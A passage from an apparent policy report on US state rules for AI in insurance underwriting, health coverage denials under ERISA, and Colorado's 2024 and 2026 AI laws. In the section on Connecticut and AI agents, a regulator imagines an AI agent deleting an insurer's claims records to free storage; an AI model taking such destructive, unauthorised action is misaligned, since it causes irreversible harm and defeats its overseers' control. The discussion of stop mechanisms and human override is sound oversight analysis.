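4. If there is a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5 per cent in premiums, find out which external data contribute to it.

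Insurers seldom ask about race, so the draft had them estimate it from names and addresses. The method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood:

probability of a race, given name and place ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(neighbourhood | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, leaving other groups aside. The odds that the applicant is Black start at 1 to 1. If the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.3 per cent of all Black residents but only 0.1 per cent of white residents, the odds rise to 3 to 1. If the applicant's first name is also twice as common among Black people as among white people, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 per cent.

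The estimates are sometimes wrong, and the errors tend to make disparities look smaller. For example, an insurer might approve 90 per cent of white applicants and 84 per cent of Black applicants, a gap of six points. Say a fifth of the people it classifies as Black are white, and 5 per cent of those it classifies as white are Black. If misclassified people are approved at the usual rate for their true group, the insurer will measure approval rates of 89.7 per cent for white applicants and 85.2 per cent for Black applicants, a gap of 4.5 points. Under the draft, the insurer could stop there.

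The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's main trade association, wrote a rival draft. In July 2024 the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) sent the division comments on the ACLI draft, supporting Colorado's aim and offering technical advice on designing the test.

The Colorado Division of Insurance had still not adopted testing rules when life insurers' annual reports came due that December. The reports were supposed to describe the companies' testing, and insurers asked what to write without such rules. The division responded with *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. A later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests until the state adopts standards for their type of insurance, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Their other duties remain in force, including the duty to have a system for catching discrimination.

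### New York's letter

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own proposal in early 2024. Bailey (2024) reported in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* that the department expected insurers to set up governance procedures for AI and to test models and variables for fairness before using them. The proposal used Colorado's term, "external consumer data and information sources", which suggests that the department's staff had read Colorado's rules. The department issued the final version on July 11, 2024 as a circular letter, a form of guidance much like a model bulletin.

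The letter covers underwriting and pricing. An insurer should first check whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should ask whether there is a legitimate and fair explanation, and then look for a less discriminatory way to meet the same business need. The Federal Trade Commission had looked for a less discriminatory alternative for credit scores and had not found one.

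New York suggests several ways to measure an adverse effect but sets no threshold for passing. In the example above, the true gap of six points would have triggered further tests under Colorado's draft. A New York insurer could instead calculate that it approved Black applicants at 93 per cent of the rate for white applicants, and would have to judge for itself whether that was a problem. This flexibility suits companies with unusual products, but it means two insurers' results may not be comparable.

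### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC's members unanimously adopted the Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI on December 4, 2023, according to JD Supra's *States Continue to Develop Law and Guidance in This Area*. The bulletin draws on existing state law. The expectations in Connecticut's version, the Insurance Department's *Bulletin MC 25*, rely partly on the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

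Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for using AI responsibly. Senior managers should run it and answer to the board, and the programme should cover each system from design to retirement. An insurer can do less for a system that poses little risk to customers.

The programme should include validating, testing and retesting AI systems. The bulletin encourages insurers to check for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination, but does not prescribe a method, a threshold or a schedule. Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, has discussed how the vague word "testing" leaves companies "frozen", according to podcast notes from the software company Zinnia.

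An insurer is also responsible for systems it buys. It should examine a vendor before signing a contract, and where appropriate the contract should let the insurer audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Guideline 48 took the same approach to captive insurers.

Finally, the bulletin lists documents that a regulator may request during an investigation or examination. In the Milwaukee nurse's case, Wisconsin's commissioner could demand the insurer's AI programme, its tests of the underwriting program and its contract with the developer. The bulletin gives the nurse no right to see these documents or to challenge the refusal.

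By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin (NAIC, 2026). Alaska was the first, in February 2024, and 21 jurisdictions had adopted it by the end of that year. Four more followed in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026.

The list puts California, Colorado, New York and Texas in a separate group because they have their own rules or guidance. Texas issued its own in 2020, and California's, from 2022, concerns allegations of racial bias in the industry. The other 22 states, including Florida, are in neither group. Their general insurance laws still apply to AI, but their commissioners have not issued the bulletin or comparable guidance. Once again, several of the largest states have not adopted a common text.

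The 25 adopters do not all have the same rule either. The NAIC warns that its list of adopters does not show whether a state's version contains every element of the model. Connecticut, for instance, added an annual certification that the model lacks (Day Pitney, 2024). But it also withdrew a 2022 notice on big data and discrimination, and Day Pitney, a law firm, was unsure whether this would change enforcement. If enforcement did soften, adopting the common text would have weakened a strict state's rule, as happened with the NAIC's dividend standard in the 1990s.

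### From a bulletin to an examination

The NAIC's surveys of insurers between 2021 and 2025 gave it some idea of how common AI was. Of the companies that answered, 88 per cent of car insurers, 70 per cent of home insurers and 58 per cent of life insurers said they used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. Among health insurers, 84 per cent said they already used it.

The bulletin is better judged by how many insurers test for bias. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, March 2026) sets out the NAIC's case against federal preemption. It cites the surveys as an empirical record of AI use and describes state supervision as "highly coordinated and consistent", but gives no figures on testing. In any case, surveys can only show what companies report about themselves.

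The NAIC therefore began drafting the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard set of questions for regulators to ask insurers. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Of these, California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana had not adopted the Model Bulletin. They may have been willing to use the questionnaire because it doesn't commit them to any rule.

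The questionnaire has four parts. The fifth draft, in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), divides them as follows:

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, and how many models affect customers or the company's finances |
| B | Its AI programme, including who is responsible and how it tests its own and vendors' systems |
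| C | Details of each high-risk model, such as its developer, its limitations, when it was last tested and any action regulators have taken over it |
| D | The source and use of 24 kinds of data, including criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis |

Regulators can begin with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. Each insurer sets its own criteria for a high-risk model, so one with lenient criteria may have less to disclose in Exhibit C. To guard against this, regulators can ask for the insurer's full inventory and an explanation of how it assesses risk.

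### Avoiding twelve sets of questions

Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* explains that insurers received the questionnaire from their home state, and that the twelve pilot states might coordinate to avoid contacting the same company twice. An insurer that has already answered a question for one state can say so, and other states may accept that answer if it is still current.

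This extends to AI the way states divide the work of overseeing insurers' solvency. Accreditation supports that arrangement for solvency, but it does not cover how insurers treat customers. If Wisconsin relied on another state's inquiry into an underwriting program, it would have no assurance that the other state knew how to look for discrimination.

According to the NAIC's plan (2026), the pilot did not prevent states from taking other action on AI. While still listed as a pilot state, California announced a separate survey of insurers' AI, with a public workshop on December 15 and answers due on December 30, 2026. The state will use the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Some of the survey's questions, on governance and vendors, overlap with the pilot's.

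### What the industry wanted

Trade groups criticised the project heavily before it began, when regulators expected ten companies to take part, according to Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The life insurers' objections were the most specific. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, wrote on behalf of ACLI that examinations have real consequences for companies, so regulators should not use answers from an experiment against the companies that volunteered for it. The association sent a marked-up draft with its letter. Regulators accepted few of its main requests:

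| ACLI's request, December 2025 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| Make participation voluntary | Let each state decide whether to require it |
| Run the pilot the same way in every state | Let each state change or add questions |
| Let companies submit inventories they already keep | Let companies propose this in place of Exhibit A |
| Generally accept answers given to another state in the past 12 months | Left this to the regulator's discretion |
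| Exclude algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously | Included models that advise a human |
| Ask only about direct effects on consumers | Kept the questions about companies' finances |
| Remove Exhibit D | Kept it, with one column fewer |

ACLI had a good point about consistency. If each state changes the questions, companies have more work, and regulators can't easily combine the answers to see what is happening nationwide.

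Its proposal to exclude algorithms that do not decide autonomously was less reasonable. A program that advises a human underwriter to refuse thousands of applicants can do as much harm as one that refuses them itself, especially if the underwriter rarely disagrees. Insurers that want to show they control their AI tend to stress the human's role. Edin Imsirovic of A.M. Best, the insurance rating company, told regulators in August that the most common answer he got to questions about governance was that a human was in the loop, but that he had seen few documents supporting that answer.

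### What the pilot reported

The working group running the pilot met in Columbus, Ohio, on August 13, 2026. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner and the group's chair, said that the twelve states had been meeting nearly every week instead of monthly, as originally planned. Some states had asked companies the questions during examinations already scheduled, while others had sent a separate questionnaire. Florida's representative called the process effective because the states had worked together closely. The minutes do not record how many models the insurers disclosed, how many they had tested for bias, or whether any state found a problem.

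The fifth draft followed at the end of the month. Its new name, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, reflects an argument about scope. Companies had asked who would receive the questions and when, and the NAIC's staff added text explaining that regulators would decide this under their existing examination handbooks.

The draft also gives generalised linear models their own columns in Exhibit A and describes them as a form of machine learning. Insurers have used these statistical formulas for decades, particularly to price car and home insurance. If the draft did not list them, an insurer might leave its main pricing formula off the form by arguing that it is not AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported the wider scope in September.

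The states planned to finish their pilots around the end of September, publish a sixth draft in October and consider a seventh for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting in November. Adoption would make the supplement available to every insurance department, but the supplement describes its exhibits as optional. A separate NAIC group published a draft framework in December 2025 for regulating the companies that supply insurers with data and models, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

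### Connecticut and AI agents

Some newer systems can act as well as advise. An AI agent might read a claim, look up the policy and send the payment without anyone approving each step. Imsirovic told the August meeting that most insurers' AI agents were still in early pilots and did low-stakes work such as answering common questions. For agents with more power, he wanted a record of every action, a way to stop the system and restore its earlier state, and a person with the authority to overrule it.

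Gennady Stolyarov, from Nevada's insurance department, distinguished errors that a company can correct from errors that it can't. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, an employee can correct it. But an AI agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage could do damage from which the company never recovers.

Connecticut has proposed a rule that would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026). Requiring ongoing testing goes further than the Model Bulletin's general call for retesting. How much the rule helps with the uncertainty Hershman has described will depend on whether Connecticut specifies what to test for and what result is good enough.

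### Process and outcomes

These rules do somewhat better on three of the four tests for state experiments than on the fourth, measurement. They do differ: Colorado has a binding regulation, New York has a detailed letter, 25 jurisdictions have some form of the bulletin and 22 states have issued nothing comparable. But the differences may be hard to see in practice, because a national insurer is likely to write one AI programme for the whole company. It may then supervise its models in much the same way for a customer in Florida as for one in Connecticut.

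States have also learned from one another, mainly about procedure. New York adopted Colorado's terms, and both states expect the kind of governance the bulletin recommends. The pilot has let regulators exchange information far more often than usual. But a state considering Colorado's disparity test cannot learn how it works in practice, because no insurer has had to run it.

The effects of a state's rule mostly stay within that state, as they do with bans on credit scores. They would spread if states relied on an insurer's home state and stopped asking their own questions.

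Almost nobody has measured the results. None of the four exhibits requires an insurer to report its approval rates or prices by race, and regulators keep insurers' answers confidential, so outside researchers cannot use them to compare states. Imsirovic warned that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. A regulator who collects only policies may not be able to tell them apart.

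The District of Columbia is an exception. Its insurance department used an examination of car insurers to study what drivers actually paid, and inferred the drivers' race. *DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking Reveals Findings of Study* (2024) reports that Black drivers paid 1.46 times as much as white drivers on average, a gap of $326 a year, and Hispanic drivers paid 1.20 times as much. Errors in inferring race would tend to make these measured gaps smaller than the true ones.

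DISB's full report, *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, identifies several actual or potential reasons for the higher premiums. For example, Black and Hispanic drivers had more minor or at-fault accidents (Carrier Management, 2024). The gap therefore does not prove that insurers discriminated unfairly. The study was not designed to isolate the effect of AI, but it shows that a small insurance department can use its existing powers to measure outcomes by race, without waiting for insurers to collect racial data or for regulators to agree on what counts as AI.

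## AI in health coverage decisions, where federal law displaces state law

States can question a car or life insurer about its AI because the insurer needs their permission to do business. But most Americans who get health coverage through a job belong to plans that a 1974 federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. States have begun to limit the software used to help refuse medical care, but those limits generally do not apply to these plans, and Congress has not passed equivalent limits.

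### Where software enters the decision

Many health plans require prior authorisation, so a doctor must get the plan's approval before giving certain treatments. Suppose a doctor wants a stroke patient to spend two weeks in a rehabilitation centre. The plan checks whether its terms cover the stay and whether the stay is medically necessary. It may check again during the stay and when the bill arrives.

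*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, explains that insurers have long used simple decision trees to approve routine requests. Newer programs learn from past claims to predict how the plan would decide, and they can sort requests for human reviewers or settle them without human involvement. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of companies selling individual medical policies in the NAIC's 2025 survey were using AI for prior authorisation or exploring it. Doctors also use AI to prepare requests and bills, and patients use it to write appeals.

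The complaints are about denied coverage. A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, after the company automated its reviews. The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (2025) adds that plaintiffs in a class action accuse the company of using an algorithm to wrongfully deny coverage, and allege that judges overturned about 90 per cent of its denials on appeal.

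The timing does not prove that software caused the increase. The 90 per cent figure can cover only denials that somebody appealed. If patients appealed 10 of 1,000 denials and won nine, the reversal rate would be 90 per cent, but nobody would have checked the other 990.

### What the state laws require

California led with SB 1120, enacted in September 2024. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

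The software must also take account of the individual patient. A plan could not cut the stroke patient's stay to eight days solely because its software calculated that similar patients usually leave by then. State regulators may inspect the software, and the plan must periodically review the software's accuracy. A plan that refuses a request must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

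Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2025. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Minnesota, Utah and Washington followed in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), each of which omits some states the other lists. Illinois already barred insurers from relying solely on an automated process to refuse care as unnecessary. At least thirteen states now have such laws, up from the nine KFF had counted by April, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Illinois and Indiana also passed laws in 2026 against automated downcoding, in which an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper service than the one billed.

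Most state attempts to regulate AI in health coverage decisions have failed or stalled. *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions*, a tracker from Public Citizen, which promotes such laws, had 57 entries in October 2025. Five had become law, and governors had vetoed two.

All the laws that passed require a person to be involved in refusing care as medically unnecessary, but they differ on how much that person must do and what the plan must disclose. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four of the states below.

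| State | Who decides a denial | What the plan must disclose about AI |
|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed professional; software may not deny | Its written policies on AI, on request |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis | Its use of AI, to the state, doctors, patients and the public |
| Iowa | AI may do the initial review but may not be the sole basis | Nothing specific to AI |
| Georgia | A person, in a review that includes a clinician of the relevant kind | No explicit duty to tell patients or doctors |
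| Utah | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Its use of AI, to the state and on its website |
| Washington | A licensed professional; AI may not be the sole means | The share of denials that AI aided, to the state each year |

Washington State evidently borrowed its text from California. In both states, reviewers must consider the same three things, and software may not rely solely on group data. States copied this text without a model law from the NAIC, whose bulletin on AI covers health insurers only in general terms.

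As with the laws on credit scores, a ban on using AI as the "sole" basis for a decision still lets insurers rely on it heavily. *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible*, an article from the progressive advocacy group Roosevelt Forward, reports that UnitedHealthcare, Cigna and Humana face lawsuits over programs that can review a case in seconds, and that the insurers say AI only assists their decisions. If that is true, such a ban would change little. California's rule is stricter because it specifies what the professional must consider, but it sets no minimum time for the review, so a doctor could still accept nearly every recommendation the program makes.

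Most of these laws also apply only to judgments of medical necessity. KFF notes that they do not necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as a decision that the plan excludes a treatment. Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, objects that most of the laws let insurers define medical necessity and do not require neutral experts to check a program before insurers use it.

### How ERISA displaces state law

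The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the pensions and other benefits that private employers offer. Its preemption provision works in three steps.

1. Federal law displaces state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Other laws*. A state law on how health plans review claims normally does.
2. A savings clause then rescues state laws that regulate insurance. If an employer buys its workers' cover from an insurer, the state can still regulate that insurer.
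3. The deemer clause limits the rescue. A state may not deem an employer's plan to be an insurer in order to regulate it. A self-funded plan, in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, therefore escapes state insurance law.

In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the third step. FMC's self-funded plan had paid for an employee's daughter's treatment after a car accident and sought repayment from her legal settlement, which Pennsylvania law forbade. The Court agreed that the law regulated insurance but held that it could not bind a self-funded plan. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued for this result in its *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, reasoning that Congress let states regulate insured plans indirectly, through the insurer, but gave them no such power over self-funded ones.

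Wooten (2014), in *A Legislative and Political History of ERISA Preemption, Part 4*, finds that a major reason Congress worded the general preemption clause so broadly was doubt that the deemer clause would work on its own.

### Two colleagues with the same card

Rosa and Ben work for the same company in Sacramento and carry cards with the same insurer's logo. Rosa chose a plan that the company buys from the insurer. Ben chose the company's self-funded plan, for which the insurer only processes claims. Both need two weeks of rehabilitation after a stroke, and the insurer's program recommends denying coverage to both.

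Under California law, a licensed professional must consider Rosa's history and her doctor's recommendation before the insurer can refuse her request, and her doctor can telephone that person. The state can also inspect the program and penalise the insurer. Ben has none of these protections under state law. The insurer may still handle his request the same way, since running two processes would be inconvenient and many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials. But if the insurer lets the program refuse his request by itself, he can't invoke SB 1120, and California can't enforce it for him.

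Most workers with employer coverage are in Ben's position. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* found that 71 per cent of them are in self-funded plans, up from 67 per cent in its *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025). The 2026 share was 85 per cent at firms with at least 200 workers and 25 per cent at smaller ones. The survey includes state and local governments, whose plans ERISA does not cover, so the share beyond the reach of state law is somewhat lower.

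An employer can also move from Rosa's position to Ben's by paying claims itself. It can do this without relocating, whereas life insurers had to send their reserves to another state to escape strict rules. Employers have many other reasons to self-fund, and the state AI laws are too new to explain the increase since 2025.

In principle, the split offers an unusually good test of a state rule. A researcher could compare Rosa's plan with Ben's, which share a state, an insurer and perhaps a program, although only one is subject to the AI law. But states would struggle to collect the data, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that ERISA prevented Vermont from requiring self-funded plans to report their claims to a state database.

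### The federal rules that do apply

Ben has some rights. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims. If he appeals to the plan over a medical judgment, Labor Department rules require the plan to consult a health professional with suitable training. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then lets him appeal to a reviewer independent of the plan. These rules help Ben mainly if he appeals a refusal. The Labor Department has not explained what "full and fair" means when software makes or influences the first decision.

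ERISA also requires those who run a plan to act in its members' interest and to monitor the companies they hire. KFF reports that courts and regulators have rarely applied this duty to health plans, and that no member has yet won a case against an employer for breaching it. The Labor Department, however, sued one large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without judging each patient's medical need. The company settled and paid into a fund for those patients. The case did not necessarily involve AI, but it suggests that existing law can be applied to some automated denials when the department chooses to act.

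Federal law is more specific about Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. States generally cannot regulate Medicare, but federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar these plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. They also require a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. These requirements resemble the core of California's law. A retired colleague of Rosa's in a Medicare Advantage plan would therefore have protection much like hers, while Ben, whose state's rules are also displaced by federal law, would not.

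The federal rules have gaps too. The Trump administration did not finalise a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage plans' AI. Oliva thinks the existing rule shares the weaknesses of the state laws. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, a managed care plan must have "an individual" with suitable expertise make any decision to deny coverage, but the regulations do not mention AI.

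The federal government now uses AI in coverage decisions too. Since January 2026, the WISeR pilot has used AI companies to review requests for certain services in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Manatt Health reports that federal officials found that Vertix Health, the company running the pilot in Washington, had missed the required 72-hour limit for decisions. In June, a House committee voted to bar spending on the pilot in the next fiscal year. The ban was part of a bill that neither chamber had passed at the time.

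### One national plan and fewer remedies

Employers value ERISA's preemption because it lets them run one plan across the country. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described Congress's goal as ensuring that employers would not face conflicting or inconsistent state and local rules. Without preemption, a company with staff in thirty states might need to track thirty sets of rules on who reviews a request, what the refusal letter contains and what to report. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, wants Congress to clarify how far preemption extends, to stop states from eroding it and give employers and workers more certainty.

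This argument is stronger for some rules than others. If every state could dictate which treatments a plan covers, a company with staff in several states could not offer them all the same benefits. Requiring a clinician to decide denials is less disruptive. A plan that followed California's rule everywhere would probably satisfy most other states on that point, although the states' reporting requirements would still differ.

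Critics focus on the legal remedies patients lost. State law often lets policyholders claim damages for harm caused by an insurer's wrongful refusal. Under ERISA, a patient who wins in court generally gets only the benefit the plan owed, and perhaps legal fees. If Ben's plan wrongly refuses $20,000 of rehabilitation and he never fully recovers his speech, it might have to pay the $20,000 but nothing for the lasting harm, so it risks little by refusing. Rosa faces the same limit, because the savings clause preserves state regulation of her insurer but not most state lawsuits over refused benefits. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that ERISA barred two Texas patients from suing under a state law that made insurers liable for careless treatment decisions.

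The employers' case for uniformity does not justify weak remedies, because Congress could have paired a single national standard with stronger ones. It also does not justify leaving self-funded plans without a specific rule on algorithms when Medicare Advantage plans have one.

### What states can still reach

States can set rules for the plans they pay for. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

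Oliva proposes reaching private employers' plans as well, by regulating the software's developer. A state office staffed with data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would have to validate a coverage algorithm before anyone could use it, and would monitor it afterwards, much as the federal government oversees high-risk medical devices. Patients could sue over violations. In *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, a favourable review of Oliva's article, Monahan (2026) explains that ERISA does not generally displace product safety laws just because benefit plans buy the products. A law on coverage software might therefore survive where a law on coverage decisions would not.

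This reverses the approach states took to captive reinsurers and AI vendors. Those companies were hard to regulate directly, so states put the duty on the insurer. In Ben's case, the developer may be easier for the state to regulate than the plan. The theory would be harder to apply to an insurer that builds its own program, since the state would be regulating the design of the insurer's claims process.

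Oliva acknowledges that courts could still find such a law preempted. Monahan notes that the law would then still cover insured plans, government and church plans, and Medicaid managed care, leaving out only self-funded employer plans. Monahan also includes Medicare Advantage, but this is doubtful because states have limited power over Medicare. The law would add a check on the program before Rosa's insurer could use it, but Ben would again depend on federal rules.

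## Colorado's law on consequential AI decisions

State rules on insurance and health coverage each deal with one industry. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a general law on AI in consequential decisions, which would have put the same basic duties on landlords, employers, lenders and schools. The law never took effect, and two years later Colorado replaced it with a narrower law due to start on January 1, 2027.

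### The 2024 Act

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the Act's central duty as using reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that carried out the Act's more specific duties would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. According to HR Dive, deployers' specific duties included running a risk management programme, assessing each system's impact every year and within 90 days of modifying it, notifying the people affected, and publishing a statement about the systems in use.

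The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, age, disability or limited English. The definition excluded a company's tests of its own system for bias and the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". BSA (2024), a software trade group, reproduced the definition with its own proposed edits.

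Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations. In a letter, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025 and again at a special session that August. They agreed only to delay the start date to June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

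### The lawsuits

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court in Denver to block the Act. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* describes three of its main arguments:

- **Speech.** The Act would make xAI change what its models say on contested subjects and publish statements about how it prevents bias.
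- **Interstate commerce.** The Act would regulate work done entirely outside Colorado by a company with no office there.
- **Vagueness.** Companies could not tell what key terms in the Act meant.

The speech argument applies better to a chatbot than to a program that scores tenants. The commerce argument is also harder to make because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that affected how farmers in other states raised their pigs.

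xAI's other argument concerned equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. The company objected that the diversity exception set up a double standard based on race, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 to make a broader version of the same argument. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported, and part of a federal campaign that also includes a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement on such laws.

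The department argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities would itself cause discrimination. If a landlord's program rejected 30 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white ones, the landlord might fear liability and adjust the program by race to close the gap. But the Act covered only "unlawful" differences, so it did not require companies to remove every gap. The department replied, in the complaint summarised by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that companies would feel pressure to act before any court had decided whether a gap was unlawful. That is plausible, although existing laws against unintentional discrimination in housing and employment create some of the same pressure.

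No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On April 27, at the request of both sides, a magistrate judge barred Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing the Act until the court had decided whether to block it.

### Repeal and replacement

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 four days later and passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill built on a state working group's proposal and had broad support in both parties. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 Act since it passed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the repeal.

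Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a program's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, such as by scoring or ranking applicants. The table compares the main duties under the two laws.

| | 2024 Act (repealed) | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing discrimination law |
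| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None |
| Notice before a decision | To each person, plus a public statement about systems in use | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Main reasons, the system's role, and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or opinions |
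| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Kept for three years | Kept for three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The 2024 Act would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The 2026 Act mostly applies after a refusal, when it helps the person affected to challenge the decision. The new law is broader in one respect because it has no exemption for small companies, while the old one excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments.

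### A rejected rental applicant

Suppose Elena applies in February 2027 to rent an apartment in Denver. The landlord's screening program scores her 38 out of 100, mainly because it has wrongly matched her to an eviction case against another woman with the same name. A leasing agent sees the score and turns her down.

Under the 2024 Act, a large landlord would have had to assess the program every year for risks of discrimination. Name matching tends to produce more errors in ethnic groups where many people share a few surnames, so a careful assessment might have caught the problem before Elena applied. After refusing her, the landlord would have had to give its main reasons, let her correct the eviction record and offer an appeal.

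Under the 2026 Act, the landlord does not have to look for the problem in advance. It must post a notice that it uses such a program and, within 30 days of refusing Elena, describe the program's role in the decision. She can then ask who made the program and what data it used, correct the eviction record, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must have the power to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the program's output.

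The 2026 Act does not expressly require the landlord to give reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules would restore that duty. The August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the landlord to tell Elena her score and that it rested on an eviction record. A vague reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. The draft also presumes that human review is commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, and gives a refusal to renew a tenant's lease as an example.

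Elena would still be unlikely to get this apartment. The landlord has 30 days to send the explanation and, under the August draft, another 45 to finish the review. Under the draft, landlords are to put a refusal on hold during the review "where possible", but keeping the apartment empty for 75 days would cost about $4,750 in rent. A successful review would probably help her only with a later application to the same landlord.

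A correction might not help Elena with other landlords, because the August draft requires a deployer to correct only the data in its own systems, which would leave the error in the screening company's files. Federal credit reporting law already lets her dispute a mistake with the company that supplied the report, if she knows which one it was. A revised draft in October would give the landlord 15 days to send her a list of every outside company holding the relevant data, with instructions for contacting each one. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that deployers cannot trace all their suppliers so quickly.

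Neither law gives Elena a new right to sue if she suspects discrimination, but she can still use existing discrimination law. The 2026 Act makes clear that the program's developer may be liable as well as the landlord, each according to its share of the fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

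### Insurers

Both laws leave most insurance decisions to the state's insurance regulator. The 2024 Act treated an insurer as fully compliant if it was subject to SB 21-169, Colorado's statute on insurers' use of outside data and models. The 2026 Act does so only "in the practice of insurance" and states that the general law still applies to insurers as employers.

A Denver car insurer that used a program to reject a job applicant would owe that person an explanation and a chance for human review. The general law would not require either if the insurer used a program to refuse someone a policy. The 2026 Act lets the insurance commissioner write rules on what insurers must tell customers, which could close this gap.

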